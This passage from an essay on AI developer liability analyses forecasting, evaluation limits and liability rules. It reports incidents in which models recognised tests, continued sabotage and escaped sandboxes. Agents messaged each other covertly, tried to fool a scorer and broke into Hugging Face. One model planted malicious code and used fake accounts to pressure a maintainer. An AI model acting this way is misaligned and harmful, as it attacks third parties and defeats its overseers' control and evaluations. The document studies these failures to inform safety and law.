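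The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring AI models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. A company that followed these results would have known that hacking ability was rising quickly, but not that the next model would be so much better.

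AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Much as in the invented 20-step attack, the ability seems to have appeared suddenly if only completed attacks are counted, but the step counts show a large improvement on a model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

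Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Someone extending the trend line would have expected a model this capable around November 2026, and the confidence interval corresponds to dates from July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead by the same measure.

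Anthropic may have been able to forecast more accurately than this. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fit the trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models, although the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. Anthropic chose the model's size, which outsiders could only guess. Earlier models also gave some warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026.

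Even so, the model's precise strength would have been hard to predict. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, but the version that partners received in April was much stronger. A forecast that matched the early version would have greatly underestimated the April one.

### The record of forecasts

People who forecast AI progress have mostly underestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Two of Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but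 models scored 53% by the end of 2025.

Experts did far worse at predicting mathematical discoveries. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

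Forecasters have also expected a dangerous capability to arrive later than it did. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most did not expect this before 2030. When the institute and its partners ran the comparison, they found that a model from April 2025 had probably already matched such a team.

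Forecasters make such mistakes partly because they have to decide whether a recent acceleration will last. In Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, the rate of progress rose by 90% in April 2024. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

Pretraining loss, the quantity that developers predict best, has also begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Across 13 models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A further fall of 0.05 would take less than four months on the new trend, compared with two years and three months on the earlier one.

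That may be weaker evidence against predictability than it looks. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the acceleration largely matches what people already knew: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, its staff could have seen the acceleration coming, even though it couldn't have been predicted from a trend line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, adds that two broader measures of capability show no similar break. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A sudden change in loss therefore doesn't always produce an equally sudden change in what models can do.

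Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. They have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, so their accuracy may be partly luck. But courts judge negligence by the standard of a reasonable person in the defendant's position, and these leaders were in that position. A developer whose own executives correctly predicted a capability would gain little from showing that superforecasters had not.

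### Class, date, strength and exact form

Developers could foresee hacking as a general class of danger years in advance. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, warned that AI could automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. In December 2023, OpenAI listed cybersecurity among the risks it would track in its own models. Mythos Preview appeared more than eight years after the first warning and more than two years after the second. Emergent misalignment, however, surprised even specialists. Developers can therefore usually predict the class of a danger, but those that look only for known classes will sometimes miss a new one.

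The date is harder to predict. Where researchers had measured a skill regularly, as they had with hacking, extending the trend missed the date by about seven months. The error was nearly three decades in the survey about mathematics, which relied mainly on judgement. Most of these forecasts were too late, so a developer should prepare for a dangerous ability to arrive earlier than its central forecast, and should start measuring the skill while its models are still bad at it.

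A developer can probably predict how strong a capability will be about one generation ahead, and only for skills it already measures. Snell's method worked for up to four times the computing power, and only in some cases. The improvement from 16 to 22 steps between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was also the difference between never finishing the attack and sometimes finishing it. Developers should therefore forecast a range and plan for the dangerous end of it.

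Nobody has shown that they can predict the exact form a dangerous capability will take. Anthropic could not have used a scaling law to predict which flaws Mythos Preview would find in which browser, nor could the first team to study emergent misalignment have used one to predict that a model trained on insecure code would talk of enslaving humans. But where a claimant has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, a developer releasing a capable programming model in 2026 can dispute only when the danger of hacking would arise and how serious it would be.

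## What pre-deployment evaluations make foreseeable

A developer can predict from a scaling trend that its next model will probably be good at hacking, but it has to test the finished model to find out what the model does. Each result affects what the developer knew, or should have known, when it released the model.

If a test reveals a danger, the developer has actual knowledge of it and can no longer call it unforeseeable. The parties then argue about whether the developer responded reasonably. If the developer skipped a test that a reasonable developer would have run, a court can treat it as knowing what the test would have revealed. This is called constructive knowledge, and it follows from the duty to test in *Borel*. The claimant still has to prove that the test would have revealed the danger, and may need access to the old model to do so. A test that finds no danger is good evidence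 of reasonable care, but only for dangers that it could have found.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times and it never misbehaves. The model may still fail too rarely for 3,000 runs to reveal. If it failed 0.1% of the time, the developer would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If people then use the model 5 million times, the test result is consistent with anything from no failures to about 5,000.

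In Case C, the developer saw a dangerous behaviour twice in 10,000 runs. That rate suggests about 1,000 failures in 5 million uses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 3,600. The upper bound is about 3,150 failures when calculated in the same way as the 5,000 for the developer that saw no failures. It is lower because the developer in Case C ran more tests. A court would therefore misread the evidence if it treated the two observed failures as more alarming than the clean record.

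The figure of 5,000 is roughly the highest number of failures that the tests leave plausible, so a claimant should not present it as a forecast. Whether a reasonable developer would accept that uncertainty depends on the harm. The developer might tolerate 5,000 rude answers but would not tolerate 5,000 sets of usable instructions for a weapon. The developer would need about 15 million test runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the model would fail, on average, no more than once in 5 million uses.

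These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, that the model and its tools stay the same after release, and that the testers recognise every failure. If the testers miss half the failures, the upper bound doubles to 10,000. The runs are often not independent either, because testers repeat the same requests. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 requests, each tried 100 times. The developer would know a lot about those 30 requests, but nearly 10% of all the requests people make could still trigger the behaviour every time.

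### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer can learn more from a small test than the number of failures. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a dangerous answer for each request in a small test. The probability was tiny for most requests but much higher for a few.

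They then looked at how the highest probabilities rose as they added requests. The rise was regular enough to extrapolate, so they could estimate the worst cases in a much larger set of untried requests. Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping users make dangerous chemicals, and worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the original test.

This weakens the defence that a failure was too rare to notice. A developer with 3,000 safe answers may already have evidence that some requests came close to producing a dangerous answer. Developers can calculate these probabilities more easily than outsiders because they have full access to the model. But the method works only if the developer has thought of the behaviour and later users make requests similar to those tested. It would have helped much less in Case A, where users gave the model tools that did not exist when it was tested.

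### Weak elicitation

The arithmetic above is about how often a model does something it can already do. In Case A, the developer wanted to know whether the model could hack at all, and repeating a poor test thousands of times would not have answered that.

Suppose a developer had reason, before testing, to think there was a 20% chance that its model had a dangerous hacking ability. If its tests would find such an ability nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. The chance falls only to about 15% if the tests are simple prompts that would find the ability three times out of ten. A developer that ran only the simple prompts has learned very little, and a court should give its clean result little weight.

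Scores can also hide what a model can do. OpenAI tests hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the set includes 198 tasks that none of its models had solved before July 2026, some of which may be impossible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, 93% of the tasks they had been discussing with one another came from those 198. The tasks with the lowest scores, which would have suggested a limit on the models' ability, had led to the most dangerous behaviour. Testers could have seen that behaviour only by examining what the agents did.

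### Models that recognise a test

Good elicitation may not reveal a dangerous propensity if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) note that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so most often in the scenarios that mattered most, such as those about resisting shutdown. OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs of test awareness in that model than in its predecessor.

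UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Anthropic's Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, though it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. When AISI instead started the test partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A developer that ran only the first test would have missed this worrying behavior, and its clean result, though honestly obtained, would have been misleading.

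Testers can make it harder for models to recognize a test by making it more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that models could not reliably tell apart from real use. Since that method was published in April 2026, a large developer that relies on obviously artificial tests has had to explain why. It could reasonably answer that no method works for every model, but it should at least have measured how often its own model suspected a test.

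### Conditions unlike real use

Even a model that doesn't notice it is being tested may behave differently after release, because people give it longer tasks and more access. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A day was too short to test the long-running tasks that most worried the company. Anthropic could cite the review as evidence that it took care, but not that such tasks were safe.

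Tests can also exaggerate a danger, because developers often switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, and ordinary users never use the model in that state. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company ran the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

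If the same were true in Case C, the estimate of 1,000 failures in 5 million uses would fall to about ten. This reduction would be a strong defence, but only if the developer had measured the effect of its safeguards before release. It would not help a developer that published the weights, since anyone running the model could leave the safeguards out.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking challenge with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. Its *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, which leaves one case in the other 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project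 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

The behaviour occurred at a rate of 9 in 43, so someone who ran the same challenge just ten times would have had about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer could not excuse missing the behaviour by calling it rare, but could fairly say that it had never tried this challenge under these conditions.

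UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) replayed the scenario to test the usual excuse for such behaviour, that the model thought everything was simulated. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

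They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Courts should do the same. Such reasoning makes a clean result less reassuring, but it doesn't make a bad result harmless. Once a developer has seen its model attack someone in a test, it has actual knowledge that the model may do so again, whatever the model appeared to believe.

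Anthropic had missed similar warnings in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Each time, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it had received no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits.

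Anthropic therefore had evidence of the January incident in its files for about seven months. Whether it had constructive knowledge of the incident depends on when a reasonable developer would have looked. Anthropic could argue that nobody routinely searched old tests for real break-ins before July. But after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, any developer that ran similar tests had an obvious reason to search.

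### What outside reviewers can add

A developer may ask outsiders to check its conclusions. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

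The review would help Anthropic in a dispute about the models it covers. It would help much less with a later model, because the main reason for reassurance disappears as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic thought these errors tolerable for Mythos Preview but called its practices "insufficient for more capable future models". A claimant injured by a later model would first ask whether Anthropic had corrected those errors.

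The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Material missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A claimant who obtained the internal documents might therefore have a better case than one who relied on published ones.

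Two other reviews concern the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of low risk. By November the reviewers had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

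Once a competent reviewer has explained why an evaluation method is too weak, a developer that keeps using it unchanged can't rely as much on the next clean result. The criticism gives the developer actual knowledge that its tests might miss a danger, even though it doesn't prove that any model is dangerous. That knowledge is often the hardest thing for a claimant to prove.

### Worst-case fine-tuning and Case B

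A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider how others could modify the model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to produce the most dangerous version they could. They fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and gave it suitable tools. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes these tests.

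The fine-tuned versions still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had kept on its own servers and judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. They were slightly better than other open models at some biological tasks, but not by enough to add much to the overall danger. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Other large developers now have an example of a practical test, and a developer that publishes a powerful model without trying anything similar risks being held to have constructive knowledge of whatever the test would have revealed. OpenAI's clean result could also become outdated, because outsiders may later find better data, tools or methods of fine-tuning, and the company can't recall the weights. A careful developer would therefore want a wide margin between the worst version it produces in testing and the level it considers dangerous.

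In Case B, a stranger's narrow fine-tuning led the model to give bad advice on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's tests would probably not have revealed this danger, because they measured how capable a determined attacker could make the model. To find it, the developer would also need to fine-tune copies of the model on several narrow datasets and ask those copies ordinary questions. This takes very little computing power, so cost is a weak reason for not doing it.

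If such a test revealed the problem, the developer would have actual knowledge and should at least warn people who fine-tune the model. If it found no problem, the developer would have a good defence, at least for datasets like those it had tried. A developer that ran no test is in the weakest position.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face incident is the best real example of these problems because OpenAI has published a detailed record of the weeks before it. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The evaluation itself was the dangerous activity, so foreseeability depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, each time it let the tests continue.

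The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Early sign | What it made foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents with tasks they could not complete tried to get around restrictions and began leaving messages for one another. One used a stranger's exposed login on Hugging Face. | Agents might break rules, and use other people's accounts, to finish a task. |
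| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed an agent using the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. | The restrictions could not be relied on to contain the agents. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were exchanging messages and probing the internal network. Staff advised that the test did not need to stop. | Agents in a hacking test might attack systems outside the test. |
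| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system used by the agents. | Agents might defeat the company's security, not just probe it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairing the flaws it had found. | Agents might look for new flaws once the old ones were closed. |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

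The early May events are the weakest evidence of actual knowledge, because OpenAI appears to have reconstructed them only later. The evidence is stronger from late May, when an internal team saw some of the behaviour. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its July response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. That is unlikely to help it much in an American court, because courts there generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn if the information matters to their work, even if they fail to pass it on.

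By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, cooperate without permission and attack internal systems. Together, these signs made an attack on an outsider foreseeable as a general kind of harm, although none of them alone showed that the agents would break into another company. OpenAI's best answer is that it had repaired the known flaws before resuming the tests, and that the agents escaped through one nobody knew about. The escape resembles the explosion in *Hughes*, where an expected kind of harm happened in an unexpected way.

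Some employees had apparently expected trouble. The Stack reports that on 1 July an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a public audience that models might try to take control of a system in an "overzealous" attempt to help. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the company had been warned its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Those people are unnamed, so the warnings are weaker evidence than the dated alerts, but they might be the most damaging evidence if documents confirmed them.

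The scale of the attack was much harder to foresee. Cotra joined the outside investigation believing that a few agents had escaped separately (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that more than half of them joined the attack. They also found that most of the attackers already had a way to produce the answers to their test and wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra's surprise suggests that few people could have predicted the form the attack took, but it shows little about what OpenAI should have expected, because Cotra had not seen the company's internal alerts beforehand.

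To prove carelessness, a claimant would also need to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken, and the obvious one is monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models during training, but did not run them on these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is strong evidence, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident, so a claimant would have to show that the version available in early July would also have worked.

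The company has nearly conceded the point about its early warnings. In its blog post, it wrote that, in hindsight, some of them "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could have" instead. "Should have" is much closer to the language of negligence. US federal courts generally do not let claimants use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but many do admit the findings of an investigation after an accident.

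No court has considered this yet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked the company to preserve documents.

### Does one developer's finding bind the others?

A finding about one model does not prove that another model has the same fault. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 attacked real people in about a fifth of its runs, while the other models combined did so in about one run in 79. A court would be wrong about most of these models if it assumed that each was as dangerous as the worst one.

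A published finding obliges other developers to look for the same problem in their own systems. An expert developer, as described in *Borel*, reads its competitors' system cards, and under the development-risk defence an accessible finding counts against every producer. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could work around restrictions to complete a task. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that an earlier version had escaped from a restricted environment. From then on, any company testing a model with similar skills should have considered whether its own test environment was secure. OpenAI also had a more direct reason to think about rogue agents, because it took part in the pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from agents used inside AI companies.

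The obligation is stronger when a fault appears in several companies' models. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to Mythos 5's, though less pronounced, in other providers' models. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. By the end of August, a developer could hardly argue that the problem was limited to one company.

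Published risk thresholds have a less certain effect. Developers set these capability levels in advance and promise extra precautions if a model reaches them. Fortune (2026) quoted safety experts who thought the models in the Hugging Face attack might have passed a level at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development. American courts usually let a jury consider a company's internal rules, but breaking them is not automatically negligent, because a company could then protect itself by promising less.

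Thresholds also can't serve as a legal standard on their own, because developers can easily change them. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological weapons in the August report. It may have had good scientific reasons, but a court can't let a defendant decide which dangers count. The court should treat a threshold as evidence of what the developer foresaw, and a threshold that most leading developers share as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, it can still require more than the industry customarily does.

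Other developers also need time to act on a finding. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July, one week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. AISI had deliberately left internet access on during the test, as was its standard practice until then. A week is little time to redesign a testing programme, but it is enough to pause the riskiest tests. A developer that continued such tests unchanged in September would have had a much weaker excuse.

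## Which rule leads developers to look for dangers?

A developer that tests its model may weaken its own defence. If the test reveals a dangerous ability, the developer has to fix it or risk paying for the harm. Under some rules, a developer that never ran the test can avoid liability by saying it didn't know about the danger. The rule therefore affects how many dangers anyone can foresee, because people often discover a danger only by looking for it.

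Economists compare liability rules by working out what each would cost a company that wants to minimize its costs. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, explains that strict liability works well with such a company because the company pays for its precautions and for all the harm it causes. Its costs are therefore the same as society's, so its cheapest choice is also the best one overall.

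Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, had already applied this reasoning to a company that does not know how dangerous its activity is but can pay to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise the results. Under strict liability, the company investigates whenever that is worthwhile for society. Under negligence, ignorance can be cheaper if the court judges the company only by what it actually knew, but the company has a strong reason to investigate if the court treats the failure to do so as careless in itself.

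### One test under four rules

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden capability that would cause $1 billion of harm. A test costs $20 million and finds the capability 80% of the time, and a fix costs $50 million.

Without the test, the expected harm is 100. With it, the expected cost to society is 44: 20 for the test, 4 for the fix (an 8% chance of spending 50), and 20 for harm that the test fails to prevent (a 2% chance of 1,000). The developer should run the test, but its decision depends on its own costs.

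| Rule | Developer's cost without the test | Developer's cost with the test | Does it test? | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known dangers | 0 | 24 | No | 100 |
| Negligence with a duty to test | 100 | 24 | Yes | 20 |
| Strictly read development-risk defence | 100 | 24 | Yes | 20 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 44 | Yes | 0 |

If developers are liable only for dangers they knew about, a developer gains nothing from testing and has to pay for the test and possibly a fix. Negligence with a duty to test gives developers a reason to test, because a developer that skips the test has to pay for the harm. A development-risk defence has the same effect if it is read strictly, since a developer cannot call a danger undiscoverable if an available test would have found it.

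Under both of those rules, victims bear the expected 20 of harm that a proper test misses. If a court followed *A v National Blood Authority* and the danger was of a known kind, the developer would pay for that harm too, as it would under strict liability.

### Weak tests and expensive tests

In a negligence claim, the victim must also prove that the test would probably have found the danger. That is easy if the test works 80% of the time. If it works only 40% of the time, it is still worth running, because it lowers the expected cost to society from 100 to 82. But it would probably have missed the danger in any given case, so a developer that skipped it could win every time.

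According to Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, economists call this the problem of recurring misses. The standard example is a manufacturer with 40% of the market for a harmful product. The manufacturer probably did not cause any particular injury, so it never pays. A court could solve this by awarding victims 40% of their losses. Under that approach, the developer would face an expected cost of 40 without the test and 22 with it. The court could also make the developer prove that the test would have failed, much as California's supreme court did with the hotel that had no lifeguard. Without a change like this, the negligence rule gives developers little reason to run weak tests, and the first tests for a new danger are often weak.

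A duty to test can also lead developers to test too much. In the original example, the test is worth running only if it costs less than 76. But a developer would spend up to 96 on it if testing meant paying for none of the harm the test missed, and not testing meant paying for all the harm. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that a 1992 paper by Louis Kaplow and Shavell found this tendency to investigate too much.

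Courts can avoid it by requiring only tests that are worth their cost, an approach Ben-Shahar calls "expensive foreseeability". The law would excuse a company only for dangers that were too costly to anticipate, and Hand's formula would include the cost of discovering a danger as well as the cost of preventing it. This suits emergent capabilities well, because the court would consider a test the developer could have run and what it would have cost.

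### What the example leaves out

The developer in the example knows the odds, which is unrealistic for a hidden capability. Under strict liability, it would test only if it estimated the chance of the capability at more than about 2.6%. An overconfident developer might therefore skip a worthwhile test under any of the four rules.

No rule can make a developer test for a particular danger it has never imagined. But Ben-Shahar points out that people can recognise when an activity, such as handing a loaded gun to a child, carries many unforeseen risks, and that liability can still discourage such activities. Similarly, a developer whose earlier models have surprised it can expect more surprises and pay for open-ended testing.

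The example also assumes that the developer cannot fix the capability until it has found it. If it could apply the fix to any model without testing, it could remove all the expected harm for 50, and testing first would save only 6. The example assumes that the fix always works, that the test gives no false alarms, that repeating it would find nothing new, and that courts make no mistakes. It also assumes that every victim sues and recovers in full. If victims recovered less than 30% of their losses, strict liability would no longer make the test worthwhile for the developer.

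Developers also worry about losing customers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often unnecessary for widely sold products, where market forces and regulation are relatively strong. A developer that expected a disaster to cost it more than 300 in lost business would run the test even without liability. Leading AI developers test extensively, although no court appears to have held one liable after trial for an emergent capability, so liability cannot be their only motive. But market pressure protects bystanders less well, because people may keep using a chatbot they like after someone else has used it to attack a hospital.

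Finally, the developer in the example releases the model whatever the rule. But suppose the model would earn 30 before any of these costs. Under negligence, the developer would release it and make 6, even though the expected cost to society is 44. Under strict liability, the developer would withhold it. Withholding it is right if the model is worth only 30 to society, but wrong if users and other people gain much more from it than they pay.

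### Who gains from a better test

Strict liability is the only one of the four rules under which the developer would lower its expected costs by inventing a test that costs the same as the old one but finds the capability 95% of the time. Those costs would fall from 44 to 29.75. Under negligence or the strictly read development-risk defence, they would rise slightly, from 24 to 24.75, because the developer already pays nothing for harm that the old test misses, and with the new test it would find more capabilities to fix.

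Negligence and the development-risk defence are better at spreading existing tests, because both expect developers to keep up with published research. But under these rules, a university or government institute is more likely than a developer to invent a new test.

Even strict liability rewards the inventor too little. If five developers with similar models used the new test, together they would save about 71, but the inventor would keep only 14.25 unless it could charge the others. Ben-Shahar notes that other scholars have treated safety improvements as a public good for similar reasons, and have suggested placing full liability on the company best placed to do the research.

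### Judging a product in hindsight

A court can also keep a fault-based standard but judge the product by what people know at the time of trial, as New Jersey's supreme court did in *Beshada*. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines how this affects manufacturers. It notes that courts often admit information that emerged only while people were using the product, most prominently in the asbestos cases.

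In the worked example, judging foreseeability in hindsight gives the same figures as strict liability. By the time of the trial everyone knows about the capability, so the developer pays for the harm whether or not it could have found the danger. It is therefore better off running the test before release.

Ben-Shahar's work gives a less favourable picture of what happens afterwards. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005), a preliminary draft, cites the 1998 article among studies showing that liability for products that seemed safe at launch can make it harder to get safer products onto the market and keep them there. It adds that a recall prevents future injuries but also helps past victims identify whom to sue. Nobody had sued over the cholesterol drug Baycol when Bayer withdrew it, but within a year there were nearly 15,000 lawsuits.

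The same could happen with a hosted AI model, because victims of a cyberattack often cannot tell which model the attacker used. Suppose a model has already contributed to 400 of harm and will cause another 150 if the developer keeps it online. If the developer stays quiet, victims with only a quarter of the 550 in losses will discover the connection and sue, so it expects to pay 137.5. If it withdraws the model, it loses 50 in profit and every past victim sues for a total of 400, so it loses 450. Withdrawal would prevent 150 of harm at a cost of 50, but the developer saves 312.5 by staying quiet. Higher damages would increase that saving.

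A developer that would not act on evidence of a danger has little reason to pay for research that might produce such evidence. Ben-Shahar therefore concludes that heavier liability can reduce safety research after a product's release. This conclusion is weaker for AI because a jury may add punitive damages if it learns that a developer hid a danger, and because developers covered by SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents. But these reporting duties cover incidents that a developer knows about, so they do little to make it investigate a vague suspicion.

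### Companies that hid their research

Some companies have behaved much as this theory predicts. In 1935 the president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The next year, several asbestos companies agreed to fund animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York on condition that they controlled publication. The report published in 1951 left out the evidence of tumours. In 2006 a federal judge found that American cigarette companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents over several decades.

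Ben-Shahar's main example, the painkiller Vioxx, is more ambiguous. Merck began selling it in 1999, and tentative studies soon suggested a risk to the heart. The company updated the warning labels but kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a new study confirmed the danger. That delay fits the theory, but it would also make sense if Merck thought the early evidence was weak.

These cases show that some companies hid what they had found, but they show much less about how many avoided looking for dangers, because a company that never orders a study leaves no results to discover. The asbestos and tobacco companies also wanted to protect their sales, so fear of lawsuits was not their only motive.

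Anthropic's search of its old test transcripts is evidence that AI developers sometimes look for dangers. But the company disclosed what it found only after OpenAI's disclosure, when keeping quiet would have been unusually risky.

### Does liability discourage innovation?

The best evidence on innovation comes from medicine. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that often failed. It went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. DuPont and other large suppliers then became unwilling to sell materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that this rise in suppliers' liability risk greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field.

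The developer of a general-purpose model could respond as DuPont did. If hospitals account for little of its revenue but much of its legal risk, it might stop serving them instead of making its model safer. But DuPont could do little to improve another company's implant, whereas an AI developer can test and change its own model. In that respect, the developer is more like a medical device maker.

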